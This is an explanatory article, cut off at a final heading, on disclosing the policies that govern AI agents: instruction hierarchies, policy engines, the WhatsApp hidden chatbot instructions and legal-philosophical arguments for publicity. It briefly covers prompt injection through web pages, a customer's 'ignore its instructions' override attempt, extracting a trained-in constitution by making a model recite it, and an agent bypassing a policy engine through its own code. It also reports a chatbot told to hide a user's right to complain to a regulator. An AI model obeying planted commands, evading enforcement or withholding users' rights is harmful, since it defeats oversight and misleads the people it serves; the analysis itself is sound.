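# Policy disclosure: telling users and AI agents which policies govern them

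## What a policy in force is, and whom it governs

Policy disclosure means telling people, and the AI agents that act for them, which rules govern the AI systems they deal with. A policy is a rule about what an AI system, or a person using it, may, must or must not do. (Machine-learning researchers also use "policy" in a different sense, for the function by which a trained system picks its next action.) A governed party is any person or AI agent whose choices such a rule limits or shapes. Governed parties often cannot see the rules, which may be in hidden instructions to a model, in permission software, or in website terms that few people open.

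The policy in force, meaning the rule that applies now, matters most to a governed party. The published text is usually a fair guide to it, but not always. In one harmless exception, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published new rules for its customers on October 8 in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Those rules took effect on November 12, so for five weeks the newest published policy was not the one in force.

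### One refund and six sets of rules

Suppose a woman buys a camera for exactly $500 from an online shop, doesn't like it, and asks the shop's AI agent for her money back. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools on someone's behalf. This one can look up orders, check a courier's website to see whether the parcel has come back, and pay refunds. A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trained the model behind the agent. The shop is the operator, meaning it built a product on the model and wrote the model's instructions.

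Six layers of rules touch her request.

| Layer | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Form | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer law | Legislators and regulators | The shop | Natural language | Anyone |
| Usage policy | The developer | The shop and its customers | Natural language | Anyone |
| Model specification | The developer | The model | Natural language | Anyone, if the developer publishes it |
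| System prompt | The shop, sometimes the developer too | The model, and through it the customer | Natural language | Whoever wrote it |
| Policy engine rules | The shop's engineers | The agent's actions | Code | The shop's engineers |
| Courier's website rules | The courier | Visitors, including agents | Natural language, sometimes a machine-readable file | Anyone who looks |

The law comes first because no lower-level policy can override it. European Union law lets a buyer back out of most online purchases within fourteen days. If a shop writes a shorter period into its agent's instructions, that does not change the buyer's right, but the agent may give customers the wrong period.

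The usage policy is the developer's list of what people may and may not do with the model. It hardly matters for a camera, but it matters more when an operator moves into something riskier. Anthropic's October revision, for instance, clarified requirements for health and finance uses and added controls for cases where Claude takes physical actions on its own.

A model specification is a developer's account of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) names humans as the Spec's primary audience and notes that the Spec covers the model but not the rest of the product, including monitoring, memory features and policy enforcement. Askell and Carlsmith wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude itself. It covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so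 a specialised model may run under somewhat different rules.

The constitution also shaped Claude's behaviour before Anthropic published it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss, experimenting with the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, got it to recite a long document about its values. Anthropic had trained the document into the model, as it soon confirmed, rather than putting it in the system prompt. The company released the full constitution in January 2026. Until then, outsiders could read it only by getting the model to recite it.

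The courier's rules come from an organisation that neither the buyer nor the developer has chosen to deal with. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes a harder version of this problem, in which a patient registered with a clinic in one state wants a vaccination in another. Checking his eligibility may require combining several policies that change often and resolving the inconsistencies between them. On the open web, nobody centrally controls the agents involved.

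### System prompts and the order of precedence

Most of the shop's own rules are probably in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator or developer gives a model for the whole conversation. The shop's prompt might tell the agent to offer store credit before cash, or to hand angry customers to a human. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) explain in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that these instructions take precedence over what the user types. Most providers keep them confidential and tell the model not to reveal them. For their study, the researchers had to combine officially released prompts with copies that online communities had gathered.

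Prompts also change fast, because anyone with access to the prompt can edit a line and see it apply at once, while a developer has to train a model again to change what it has learned. Neumann and colleagues note that xAI revised the prompt of its Grok chatbot several times in one week in July 2025, adding and deleting instructions about political neutrality.

Instructions from so many sources will sometimes conflict, and developers rank them to settle which one wins. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) sets out a "chain of command" with these levels, highest first. (OpenAI calls the operator the "developer".)

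1. Root: fixed rules in the Spec that no message can override.
2. System: OpenAI's own rules, which can vary with the product or the user's age.
3. Developer: the shop's instructions.
4. User: the customer's requests, along with defaults that she can explicitly change.
5. Guideline: weak defaults, such as tone, that context alone can displace.
6. No authority: web pages, other tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages.

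The model should collect every instruction that might apply and give each one the authority of its source. It should then drop any that conflict with the wording or evident intent of a higher-ranking instruction, and any that a later instruction at the same level replaces. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar. The chatbot should decline, because the dealer's instructions outrank the customer's.

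The terms on the courier's website may well bind the shop in law. But when the agent loads the page, the terms arrive as tool output, which is at the bottom level, so the model should ignore any instructions in them unless a higher-level instruction has given them authority. This is a sensible defence, since an attacker can hide commands in a web page. It also means that a site's genuine rules and an attacker's planted ones reach the model in the same form.

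OpenAI later published further editions, including one dated October 29, 2026, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that edition with an earlier version and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. One rule that concerns agents, on controlling side effects such as spending money or deleting files, moved from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. This change may make little difference in practice.

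The ranking does not show which instructions are present in a given conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about system or developer messages, and that operators may not know about messages OpenAI inserts. So the shop sets rules for its customers but may itself be governed by rules it cannot see. OpenAI promises to be open about the important rules in its own consumer products, and it encourages but does not require operators to do the same.

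### Instructing a model and enforcing a rule

Every rule in the chain of command works by instruction. The model has learned the rule or has it in the prompt, and it usually, but not always, complies. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the October 2026 edition of its Model Spec, a statement that KIberblick's German-language article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) also reports.

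OpenAI had given its reasons in March. It usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour it expects up to three months ahead, so training can lag behind the text. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it can never cover every situation that arises in use. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then fail in new situations.

A policy engine is software outside the model that checks each proposed action against written rules and then allows it, refuses it or passes it to a person. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, from Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, describes a commercial policy engine. Every action an agent sends through the product's gateway must pass a check that runs outside the agent's own code.

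AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses a refund tool as its worked example. The requirements, in English, are that only a user called John may process refunds and that refunds are limited to "$500 or less". An engineer then writes this in Cedar, AWS's language for permissions, with the condition `context.input.amount < 500`. When the agent tries to pay a refund, the engine first checks for a rule that forbids the action and denies the refund if it finds one. Otherwise, it allows the refund only if a rule permits it.

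Under the English requirement, a refund for the $500 camera goes through if John processes it, but under the code it fails because 500 is not less than 500. AWS's note beneath the code correctly gives the limit as less than $500, so this is a small slip in a manual. But if a shop put the English version on its help page and the code in its gateway, the policy in force would be the code, and the help page would be wrong.

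Enforcement is also limited because each Cedar rule depends only on who is asking, what action they want, which tool it concerns and the details attached to the request. Five refunds of $499 in a single conversation would all pass unless the shop supplied a running total with each request.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, set out what an engine would need in order to catch a pattern like that. They define each policy *j* as a function:

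π_j(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity, P is the sequence of steps it has taken so far, s\* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a shared record covering all the organisation's agents. The output, π_j, is the probability that s\* would violate policy *j*. The engine combines the outputs into one score, v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j), which the paper describes as the probability of violating at least one policy. If the outputs for two policies are 0.1 and 0.2, then v = 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28. That description is accurate only if the violations are independent, and violations of a refund limit and a fraud rule probably aren't.

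Ordinary access control is a special case of the scheme that looks only at A and the type of action. A system prompt doesn't fit the scheme, because it makes bad sequences of actions less likely but has no step that blocks them. Kaptein and colleagues also insist that compliance is enforced only when every action must pass through the engine before it executes. If the agent calls the engine of its own accord, it can skip the call. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and it leaves open the possibility that an agent that can write and run its own code might reach the refund tool without going through the engine.

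A disclosure is therefore worth more to the camera buyer if the rule is in a properly placed policy engine than if it is in the system prompt, because she learns what the agent is able to do rather than only what it will probably do.

### Four things a shop could disclose

If she asks the shop to "disclose its refund policy", she could mean four things. She may only want to know that a policy exists, for example that the agent has a spending limit or follows confidential instructions. She may want the text of the policy, in English or in Cedar. She may want an explanation of one decision, such as that the engine blocked this refund because the amount was not under $500. Or she may want to know how the shop enforces the policy, for example that the gateway checks each refund separately and that staff review an account after the third.

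Each of these can come without the others. An agent can admit to having confidential instructions without revealing their wording. OpenAI publishes the text of the Model Spec but describes it as "an interface, not an implementation" and leaves out much of the implementation. A customer could read all of Anthropic's constitution, which was more than 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long on release, without learning why her refund failed.

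Arguments about transparency can easily confuse these four. A company can answer a request for reasons by pointing to a published document. It can also refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that the explanation would expose its fraud controls, even when one sentence about a $500 limit would reveal little. Knowing that the gateway checks refunds one at a time would help a cheat much more. The right time for disclosure also tends to differ. The text of a policy can stay published so that anyone can read it before a case arises, while an explanation has to come as notice when the decision is made.

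### People and agents as audiences

The camera buyer can read a help page, ask a follow-up question, complain to a regulator or shop somewhere else. If she sends her own AI agent to get the refund, the agent needs the rule before it acts and in a form it can process, so a notice on a page it never loads won't help either of them.

The shop's agent is governed too, since the system prompt and the policy engine both limit what it does. Most customers can learn of those rules only through the agent. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a store's agent instructed not to bring up other shops and to steer any questions about them back to the store's own products. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, the agent says no and offers to describe similar items, in the reply OpenAI marks as correct. The customer gets a polite answer but never learns that an instruction lies behind it. A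 system prompt can also promote disclosure. One that Anthropic publishes for Claude lists settings the user can change, such as web search and writing style, and encourages the model to mention them when they would help.

The agent may not know the rule either, because the refund limit sits in the gateway, outside the model. Unless the shop describes the limit in the system prompt or the engine returns a reason with its refusal, the agent sees only a failed payment. It may then guess at the cause and present the guess to the customer as shop policy. If the customer sent her own agent to ask, the guess passes through a second model before it reaches her.

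## Why the governed should be told, and the case against

On October 19, 2026, *WIRED* reported on instructions that WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, had written for its support chatbot and had not meant users to see. The case is a good test of the usual arguments about disclosure, because anyone can now compare the instructions with WhatsApp's published policy and its explanation.

### What WhatsApp told its chatbot

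Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, reports that his company, Redact, noticed that the code of WhatsApp's help pages contained text browsers never displayed. Redact sells software for deleting old posts and messages, so it gains from stories like this one. But the Internet Archive kept copies of the pages, and WIRED's journalists checked the archived code, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026).

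Redact read all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help centre and counted 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of them. Most were dull, and some clarified words that people confuse. In one, WhatsApp told the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026).

WhatsApp lets people delete an account only from inside the app on their main phone, so a user who has lost her phone or number can't delete hers. On the visible help page, WhatsApp advises her to wait, since it deletes deactivated accounts after 30 days and inactive ones generally after 120 (365 in the US). A hidden block of instructions for the chatbot repeated those periods and added: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." The instructions also barred the chatbot from suggesting that WhatsApp could delete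 the account manually.

The other block applied once a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court. From then on, the chatbot was to refer legal matters to a professional and not to cite WhatsApp's terms, its privacy policy or any privacy law, "including when a user raises them directly".

WhatsApp's *Privacy Policy* (2026) for Europe tells users that they may complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or any other competent authority.

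WhatsApp spokesman Joshua Breckman told WIRED that the text was for the chatbot, not for users, and that a bug, since fixed, had put it on the pages. The company wants its support bots to give advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, notes that the blocks of text sat near a page element whose name ended in "LLMInclude", which fits the claim that WhatsApp wrote them for a language model.

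By October 18 all 102 blocks had disappeared from the pages, but the chatbot may still receive them. No one outside the company knows whether it ever followed them, because Redact read the instructions but didn't test the chatbot's answers.

### Guidance: nobody can follow an unknown rule

Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, complained in 1792 that judges made law the way a man makes it for his dog, by waiting until the animal does something wrong and then beating it. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller built a general principle out of this kind of complaint in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He imagined a king who writes a legal code, keeps it secret and announces that he will decide every case by it. His subjects, understandably, resent this. Fuller counted failure to publish the rules as one of eight ways in which an attempt to make law can fail altogether. The argument runs:

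1. The point of a rule is to guide what people do.
2. A rule can't guide people who have no way of learning it.
3. It is unfair to hold people to a rule that couldn't guide them.
4. So whoever makes a rule should make it available to the people it binds.

Fuller didn't expect everyone to read the statute book, so he asked only that rules be available. He thought publishing them was worthwhile even if only one person in a hundred read them, because nobody can tell in advance who that person will be, and other people often copy those who know the rules.

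In *Policy Cards*, Mavračić (2025) applies the argument to AI agents. He proposes a machine-readable file of rules that accompanies an agent, and argues that nobody can expect the agent to comply "without clarity about what those expectations are". He compares the agent to an employee whose role limits what she may do, an analogy that works better for some rules than for others.

A rule in a system prompt has no effect unless it reaches the model. A policy engine, however, can enforce a rule without the agent being told about it. The camera shop's gateway blocks a $500 refund whether or not the agent has been told the limit. A developer can also train a model to behave as a rule requires, without showing it the rule again when it acts. In both cases behaviour conforms to the rule without the agent consulting it, which is enough for many purposes. But an agent that hasn't been told about a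 limit will plan badly around it.

The premise about fairness applies least well to AI agents, because it needs a victim, and whether an AI system can be one is unsettled. Fuller also gave a practical reason, which doesn't need a victim. Replying to his critics in 1969, he compared law with a manager's orders to a subordinate, which also have to reach the subordinate and be clear, consistent, possible to carry out and reasonably stable. A manager who keeps the orders secret won't get the work done. An operator should therefore tell its agent the rules for the operator's own sake. Fairness still matters when a person bears the consequences. For example, if a courier's website blocks a customer's agent for exceeding an unstated limit, the customer loses access.

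The instructions in the WhatsApp case were for the chatbot and placed no requirements on the user. The rule she needed, that she may complain to a regulator, was already in a published policy. So the guidance argument gives little reason to publish the hidden instruction. It gives a better reason not to have written it, because ordering a chatbot to withhold a published rule from someone who needs it partly defeats the purpose of publishing it. Fuller covered this in a separate principle, that officials should act in line with the rules they have announced.

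### Contestation: nobody can challenge an unknown rule

A person harmed by a rule should be able to object that the rule is bad or that it doesn't fit her case. She can't object to a rule she has never heard of, so someone should tell her about it.

The middle step is the weak one, because people often challenge outcomes without knowing the rule behind them. The camera buyer knows she was refused a refund, so she can dispute the refusal without having heard of a gateway, although she will argue less well.

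An omission gives no such signal. A locked-out WhatsApp user who asks for help and is told how long to wait has no reason to suspect that the company has ruled out other answers. The argument is strongest here, especially because WhatsApp told the chatbot not to mention a place to complain.

The harm has limits. Cornelißen (2026), in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*, points out that the rights to deletion and complaint under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, don't depend on a chatbot mentioning them. The privacy policy also names the Irish regulator. But people often turn to a support bot because they haven't found the answer in the documents, and WhatsApp had forbidden the bot even to cite the privacy policy once a lawyer was mentioned.

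It would have helped users a lot if the bot had told them, in one sentence, that it can't discuss legal rights and that the privacy policy lists them. The instructions could still have stayed confidential. But someone who wants to contest the rule itself needs to see its wording. Until Redact published it, nobody outside could object that the ban covered naming a regulator as well as interpreting the law.

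A company might answer that it owes nobody a hearing because an unhappy customer can leave, whereas Fuller and Bentham were mainly concerned with states, which people can't easily leave. That answer is fair for a camera shop, which has competitors, but poor for WhatsApp, because this user is trying to leave and can't.

### Publicity: rules that work only while hidden

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political principles in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is "incompatible with publicity". He didn't fully explain why secrecy should be a sign of injustice. One way to fill in the reasoning is:

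1. If announcing a principle would defeat its purpose, that is because the people affected would resist it.
2. A principle governing people's rights is unjust if they would resist it on learning of it.
3. So a principle of this kind that works only in secret is unjust.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) is a problem for both premises. If the police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, the mafiosi would hide and the raid would fail, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. A principle can also pass the test and still be wrong. A despot whom nobody can resist could announce almost anything without defeating his purpose, so the more powerful he is, the more of his principles pass.

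A natural way to fix the raid example is to describe the principle more generally. The police can't publish the date of a surprise raid, but they can publish that they make such raids, the conditions for one and who reviews them. The encyclopedia makes a similar argument about "Glomar" responses, in which a US agency refuses to confirm or deny that a document exists. Such a refusal can be compatible with publicity if the public has debated the permitted grounds for it and procedural checks are in place. However, this fix is easy to abuse, because a principle as general as "Our chatbot follows confidential guidelines" could be fully public and still tell users almost nothing.

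For WhatsApp, the result depends on the instruction's purpose. If the company wanted to stop an unreliable chatbot from giving legal advice, it could have printed the rule on every help page and lost nothing. If it wanted to reduce complaints to regulators, printing the rule would have been self-defeating, because it would have reminded readers that regulators take complaints.

The ban's wording fits the worse purpose better than it fits Breckman's explanation. Cornelißen argues that a support bot shouldn't assess lawsuits, but that telling someone a supervisory authority exists isn't legal advice. This is far from proof, since whoever drafted the ban may have made it too broad. WhatsApp may also be large enough to achieve the worse purpose after announcing it. The instruction would then pass Kant's test without being any better.

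John Rawls made publicity a condition on principles of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People should choose such principles on the understanding that everyone will know them and will know that everyone else does. He was writing about the basic institutions of a society, which are very different from a support bot. *Publicity in morality* (Hooker, 2010) defends a similar requirement that moral rules be suitable for teaching openly and for justifying one's behaviour to others. The demand for justification applies fairly well to a company. Whoever wrote the regulator instruction would have had trouble giving it to a locked-out user as the reason for the answer she got. Cornelißen offers developers a simpler version of the requirement, advising them to write only bot instructions they could bear to see on a front page.

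Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought some practices could be acceptable only if few people knew of them. If everybody accepted that lying was sometimes legitimate, he argued, the general feeling against lying would weaken and people would lie far too much. He added that the case for such secrecy should itself stay fairly secret. A company could reason the same way about a discretionary exception, such as speeding up a deletion for a user in danger, which might become unworkable if everyone claimed it. But outsiders can't check whether a secret rule does the good its keeper expects.

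### Different rules for officials and the public

Dan-Cohen's *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984) gives the most careful defence of telling different people different things. It separates conduct rules, which guide the public, from decision rules, which guide officials. Bentham had already made the distinction using the example of theft, where "Let no man steal" is addressed to everyone and the order to hang convicted thieves is addressed to the judge.

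Dan-Cohen then imagines the public and the officials in two soundproof rooms, a condition he calls acoustic separation. Lawmakers could send each room the messages that work best there. In reality the public overhears decision rules and adjusts its conduct to them. In one of his examples, duress, a court should perhaps excuse a person who committed a crime under threat, but if everyone counted on the excuse, people might give in to threats too easily. There is therefore some reason to make the excuse clearer to officials than to the public. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) describes how judges might do this by stating boldly that ignorance of the law is no excuse while excusing some ignorant defendants in language that only lawyers follow.

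Breckman's remark that the text was for the chatbot and not for users is a short version of the same defence, and it works for most of the 102 blocks. Dan-Cohen would classify a rule by asking whether it would be given to the public or to officials if neither group could hear what the other was told. A note on which help page answers which question would go to the officials, here the chatbot, and users lose nothing by not hearing it.

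It works badly for the regulator instruction. In the examples of duress and ignorance, the less publicized rule is more lenient than the announced one, so nobody who relies on the announcement ends up worse off. WhatsApp's less publicized rule was harsher, because the company announced a right to complain and then told its chatbot not to help people use it. The instruction is also harder to keep from the public, because the chatbot talks to them directly and users can sometimes get a model to repeat its instructions.

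Dan-Cohen limited his claims to criminal law. He concluded that selective transmission is compatible with the rule of law, but he denied that this made it legitimate. His argument gives operators a good reason to write separate, more detailed rules for a chatbot, but much less reason to write rules that work against what they have told the public.

### Accountability: comparing conduct with the rule

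To hold a company to account, outsiders have to compare what it did with what it should have done. If the standard is a rule, they need to see the rule to make that comparison.

But the law and the company's public promises can also serve as standards, alongside the company's own rule. In the WhatsApp case, the privacy policy was the standard, and the hidden instruction was evidence because it showed that the chatbot was meant to leave out regulators. If a tester had found only that the chatbot never mentioned them, WhatsApp could have blamed a gap in the model's knowledge.

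Bentham argued for publicity because power gives officials reasons to misbehave, and he wanted the public to watch them. *The principle of publicity, public use of reason and social control* (Splichal, 2002) contrasts this "distrustful surveillance" with Kant's concern for public reasoning. Bentham allowed exceptions, for instance where openness would help an enemy or needlessly hurt innocent people.

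Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, apply this distrust to algorithmic decision-making. They treat companies and public bodies that make decisions about people as agents in the economist's sense, who act to some degree on the public's behalf but may serve themselves instead. These decision-makers may say that disclosure would help people cheat or would expose a trade secret. That may be true, but secrecy also hides self-serving choices, so regulators shouldn't accept the claim without scrutiny.

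Cofone and Strandburg would have the decision-maker first disclose information that gives little away, such as error rates and how they differ between groups. If the pattern looks suspicious, the decision-maker would have to explain it or disclose more. Their framework also covers generative models and AI agents. For WhatsApp, a comparable figure might be how often the chatbot named an authority when a locked-out European user asked where to complain. That figure would show how the chatbot behaved, which the leaked text can't.

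In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford reject the idea that seeing into a system amounts to being able to govern it, and they list ten limits of transparency. For instance, disclosure changes little if nobody has the power to act on it. A company can bury an important fact under unimportant ones, and the system may have changed by the time anyone looks. They would rather hold the whole arrangement of people, software and institutions accountable than look inside one part of it.

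Much of this fits the WhatsApp case. Redact had the full wording and still didn't know how the chatbot behaved. The two worst blocks were among a hundred others, and it took a company with a commercial motive to read them all. The first visible effect of the exposure was that the text disappeared from view. Still, there would have been no story without the text. Ananny and Crawford show that disclosure isn't sufficient for accountability, but the case for disclosure is only that it is often necessary. Their objection applies to a company that publishes its rules and treats the matter as closed.

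### Users who only want the problem solved

A more practical objection is that users care about results. A locked-out user wants her account gone, has never read a privacy policy and doesn't want a lecture on chatbot instructions. Surveys would have to establish how many users feel this way, but the objection is partly right regardless, because results can reveal problems that no written rule would. Cofone and Strandburg recall a system Amazon built to screen CVs, which turned out to disadvantage women. Amazon discovered this by testing the system. A model that learns from past hiring can be biased even if nobody wrote a biased rule.

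But a person can judge a result only if she knows what else was possible. The Hacker News reports that, in another hidden block, WhatsApp called waiting "the ONLY correct answer" for a user who had lost her number. A European who is told she must wait 120 days will probably accept it if she thinks there is no other route. If there is one, she would want to know about it because she cares about the result.

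Redact is an example of Fuller's one reader in a hundred. It read the help pages, journalists checked its findings, and everyone else could learn of them from the news. Most users ignore rules, which is a good reason not to push every rule at every user but doesn't justify hiding the rules from the few who would look.

### Who has to be told

The four arguments call for different disclosures to different people.

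| Argument | Who needs to know | What they need | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The governed party, or the agent acting for it | The rule it has to follow | Before it acts |
| Contestation | The person affected | That a rule applied, and where to object | At the decision |
| Publicity | Everyone | The principle, and the reason for keeping any details secret | At any time |
| Accountability | Someone able to check and to force a change | The full text and records of conduct | Regularly, and after complaints |

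Only publicity requires telling everyone in every case, and it requires the least detail. Guidance and contestation require telling only the governed party. This difference nearly disappears for a service open to the public, because anyone may become a user and a rule that any user can read is effectively public. Contestation also requires telling people beyond the person affected when the rule itself is challenged, because campaigners and lawyers usually bring such challenges and need the rule's wording.

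An auditor can satisfy the accountability argument if it is independent, examines conduct as well as policy text, and can make the company change something. The auditor needs oversight too, as Bentham would probably have pointed out, which is a reason to publish at least its findings. But an auditor can't satisfy the contestation argument, because a locked-out user is no better able to complain when someone else has read the chatbot's instructions. A good auditor might, however, have had the worst instructions removed before she complained.

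For publicity, then, WhatsApp needed to state plainly that its support bot avoids legal topics, and for contestation, it needed to point users to the privacy policy in the chat. For accountability, it needed to give someone like the Irish regulator all 102 blocks and a sample of real conversations. What it had already published was enough for guidance. WhatsApp didn't need to show every user all 102 blocks for any of the four.

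## Making a list of the policies in force

An operator has to find its policies before it can decide which ones to disclose. WhatsApp's 102 hidden blocks were easy to count because they were all in the code of its help pages, but most operators would have to search for theirs. A shop's rules may be spread across a system prompt, a gateway, a dozen tools and a supplier agreement, and a different person may have written each one.

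### From whole documents to single clauses

The work has three steps.

1. Collect the text from every layer. For the prompt and the tools, this means copying what the model receives in a live request, because the file an engineer remembers writing may be out of date.
2. Split the text into clauses. A clause is one instruction that someone could follow or break by itself.
3. For each clause, record who wrote it, whom it governs, what effect it has, which version is in force and whether anyone outside the company can see it.

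The shop needs to know who wrote each clause, because that person can usually change it or agree to publish it. It also needs to know whom the clause governs, because it may have to tell them about it. Recording the clause's effect shows whether it blocks a refund or only sends the request to staff. The shop also needs to keep old versions, because a customer who was refused by the agent in April and complains in June needs the April wording.

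*AISPA*, an audit of 88 AI products by Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), has a workable rule for splitting policy text into rows. Each unit is a continuous stretch of text, usually one sentence, that conveys a self-contained instruction, and neighbouring sentences with the same intent count as one unit. Exceptions should stay in the same row as their rule, because "refunds within 30 days" misleads people if "except sale items" is in another row.

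Lin and colleagues are checking for ethical and safety problems, so they skip what they call core logic, the instructions a product couldn't work without. A list made for disclosure should include these instructions. Instructions for handling cancellations, for example, are probably core logic, and they often affect customers.

Copying a clause is also safer than paraphrasing it. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) points out that "must" and "should" can signal different degrees of obligation and can change how a model responds.

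### Six clauses from an invented shop

Suppose a second camera shop has its own rules. Its agent handles refunds and cancellations and may haggle over some prices. One supplier, a lens maker, sells through the shop's website and sets its own prices. Part of the shop's list might look like this.

| Name | Clause | Author | Where it is | Governed party | Effect | Version | Who outside can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
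| Refund window | Give refunds within 30 days of delivery | Shop's service team | Help page and system prompt | Customer, agent | Allows, then refuses | March 3, 2026 | Anyone |
| Whole orders | Cancel whole orders only, never single items | Shop's engineers | Description of the cancellation tool | Agent, customer | Refuses | January 12, 2026 | Nobody |
| $200 check | Send refunds above $200 to a person | Shop's engineers | Policy engine | Agent, customer | Escalates | May 20, 2026 | Nobody |
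| Fraud trigger | Review any account with more than three refunds in 60 days | Shop's fraud team | Message inserted during the conversation | Customer, agent | Escalates | August 7, 2026 | Nobody |
| Regulator ban | Do not mention complaints to regulators | Shop's legal team | System prompt | Agent, customer | Withholds information | March 3, 2026 | Nobody |
| Price floor | Never sell the supplier's lens for less than $340 | Lens maker | Instructions supplied with its stock tool | Agent, customer | Refuses | Undated | Only the lens maker |

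A manager who wanted "the agent's rules" would probably ask for the system prompt, which contains only the refund window and the regulator ban.

Every row lists the customer because every clause affects her, even though most of them address only the agent. If the shop listed only whom each clause addresses, the regulator ban would look like an internal matter between the shop and its software, which is roughly how WhatsApp described its own version of the ban.

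Some clauses also control what an agent may reveal about other clauses, and the list should record the connection. For example, one prompt that Anthropic publishes, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), instructs Claude to give the principle behind a child-safety refusal but not which cues prompted it or where the line is. A shop could write a similar clause for its fraud trigger.

### Rules that are easy to miss

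Tool descriptions affect how a model behaves, but people tend to leave them off the list because they look like documentation. The model receives each tool's name, description and required inputs, and uses them to work out when to use the tool. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) therefore classes tool definitions as behavioural instructions. In experiments reported in *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), the quality of a description directly affected how likely an agent was to pick the tool. Tool definitions can also be long. Lin and colleagues' copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt has 102,000 characters, while a copy in another collection, which includes the full tool definitions, has 237,000.

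A missing tool can act as a rule too. If the shop had never built a tool to cancel a single item, the customer would face the same limit as under the whole-orders clause, but there would be no text to collect. So the list should also cover what the agent's tools can't do.

Operators can add rules after a conversation has started. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes how to do this with Claude. The operator appends a system message that applies from that point on and overrides earlier system messages where they conflict. The same kind of message can give the model a new tool or take one away. Appending a message is cheaper than editing the original prompt, because editing loses the discount on text the model has already processed. Some of these messages last for only one turn. A copy of the prompt from the start of a chat could therefore omit rules added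 later and include rules that had since been overridden or expired.

When the shop's fraud software counts a fourth refund, it inserts a message telling the agent to send the case for review. Developers insert messages too. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a prompt dated November 9, lists six reminders and warnings that Anthropic may send Claude, for example when a classifier (a program that sorts messages, here by risk) detects something. The list gives names such as "cyber_warning" and "ip_reminder" but not the text of the messages, and it explains the purpose of only one.

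Filters work outside the prompt. On Azure OpenAI, a service for building products on OpenAI's models, Microsoft checks both what users send and what the model writes. It blocks content above a severity threshold in categories such as hate and violence, and the operator's software gets an error naming the category. For example, the violence filter could block an angry customer's message before it reaches the agent. Operators can change the settings, so the thresholds belong on the list even if nobody at the shop chose them.

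A filter can also send a request to a different model. According to the same Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic redirects some queries meant for its more capable Fable models to Opus 5. When Fable 5 was released, the company said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

Suppliers can also add rules. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets suppliers send instructions with their tools, and the operator's software may put those instructions in the system prompt. GitHub (2025), a site where programmers store and share code, added such instructions to its own tools and describes the feature as acting "like a system prompt". A supplier can use them to tell a model always to use one tool before another, for example. The lens maker's price floor reaches the shop's agent this way, so the agent may be applying a rule that nobody at the shop has read.

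The model's developer may also add text to the prompt. Willison's *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* describes a test from August 2025 in which he asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API. It answered correctly, though he hadn't given it the date. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the date in French. Evidently, OpenAI had supplied the date in a hidden system prompt, which stayed in place when he added his own.

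*Prompt Governance?* describes the result as a "prompt stack", whose authors can't fully see one another's constraints. The shop therefore can't complete its list alone. It can ask its suppliers for their text. If one refuses, the shop can still list that supplier by name and mark the wording as unknown.

Collecting only what a developer publishes leaves gaps too. Anthropic explains on its *System prompts* page that it publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model. It uses that version in some chats with web search turned off, and unpublished versions in other chats.

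This can make a rule seem to have been removed. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the published prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and noticed that a rule about ending abusive conversations was missing from the newer one. But when he asked Fable 5.1, its reply described such a rule in detail and attributed it to a separate block that Anthropic adds when the feature is on. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, but this account fits Anthropic's statement about unpublished versions. Someone who compared only the published prompts would have concluded that Anthropic had dropped the rule.

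### What system prompts usually contain

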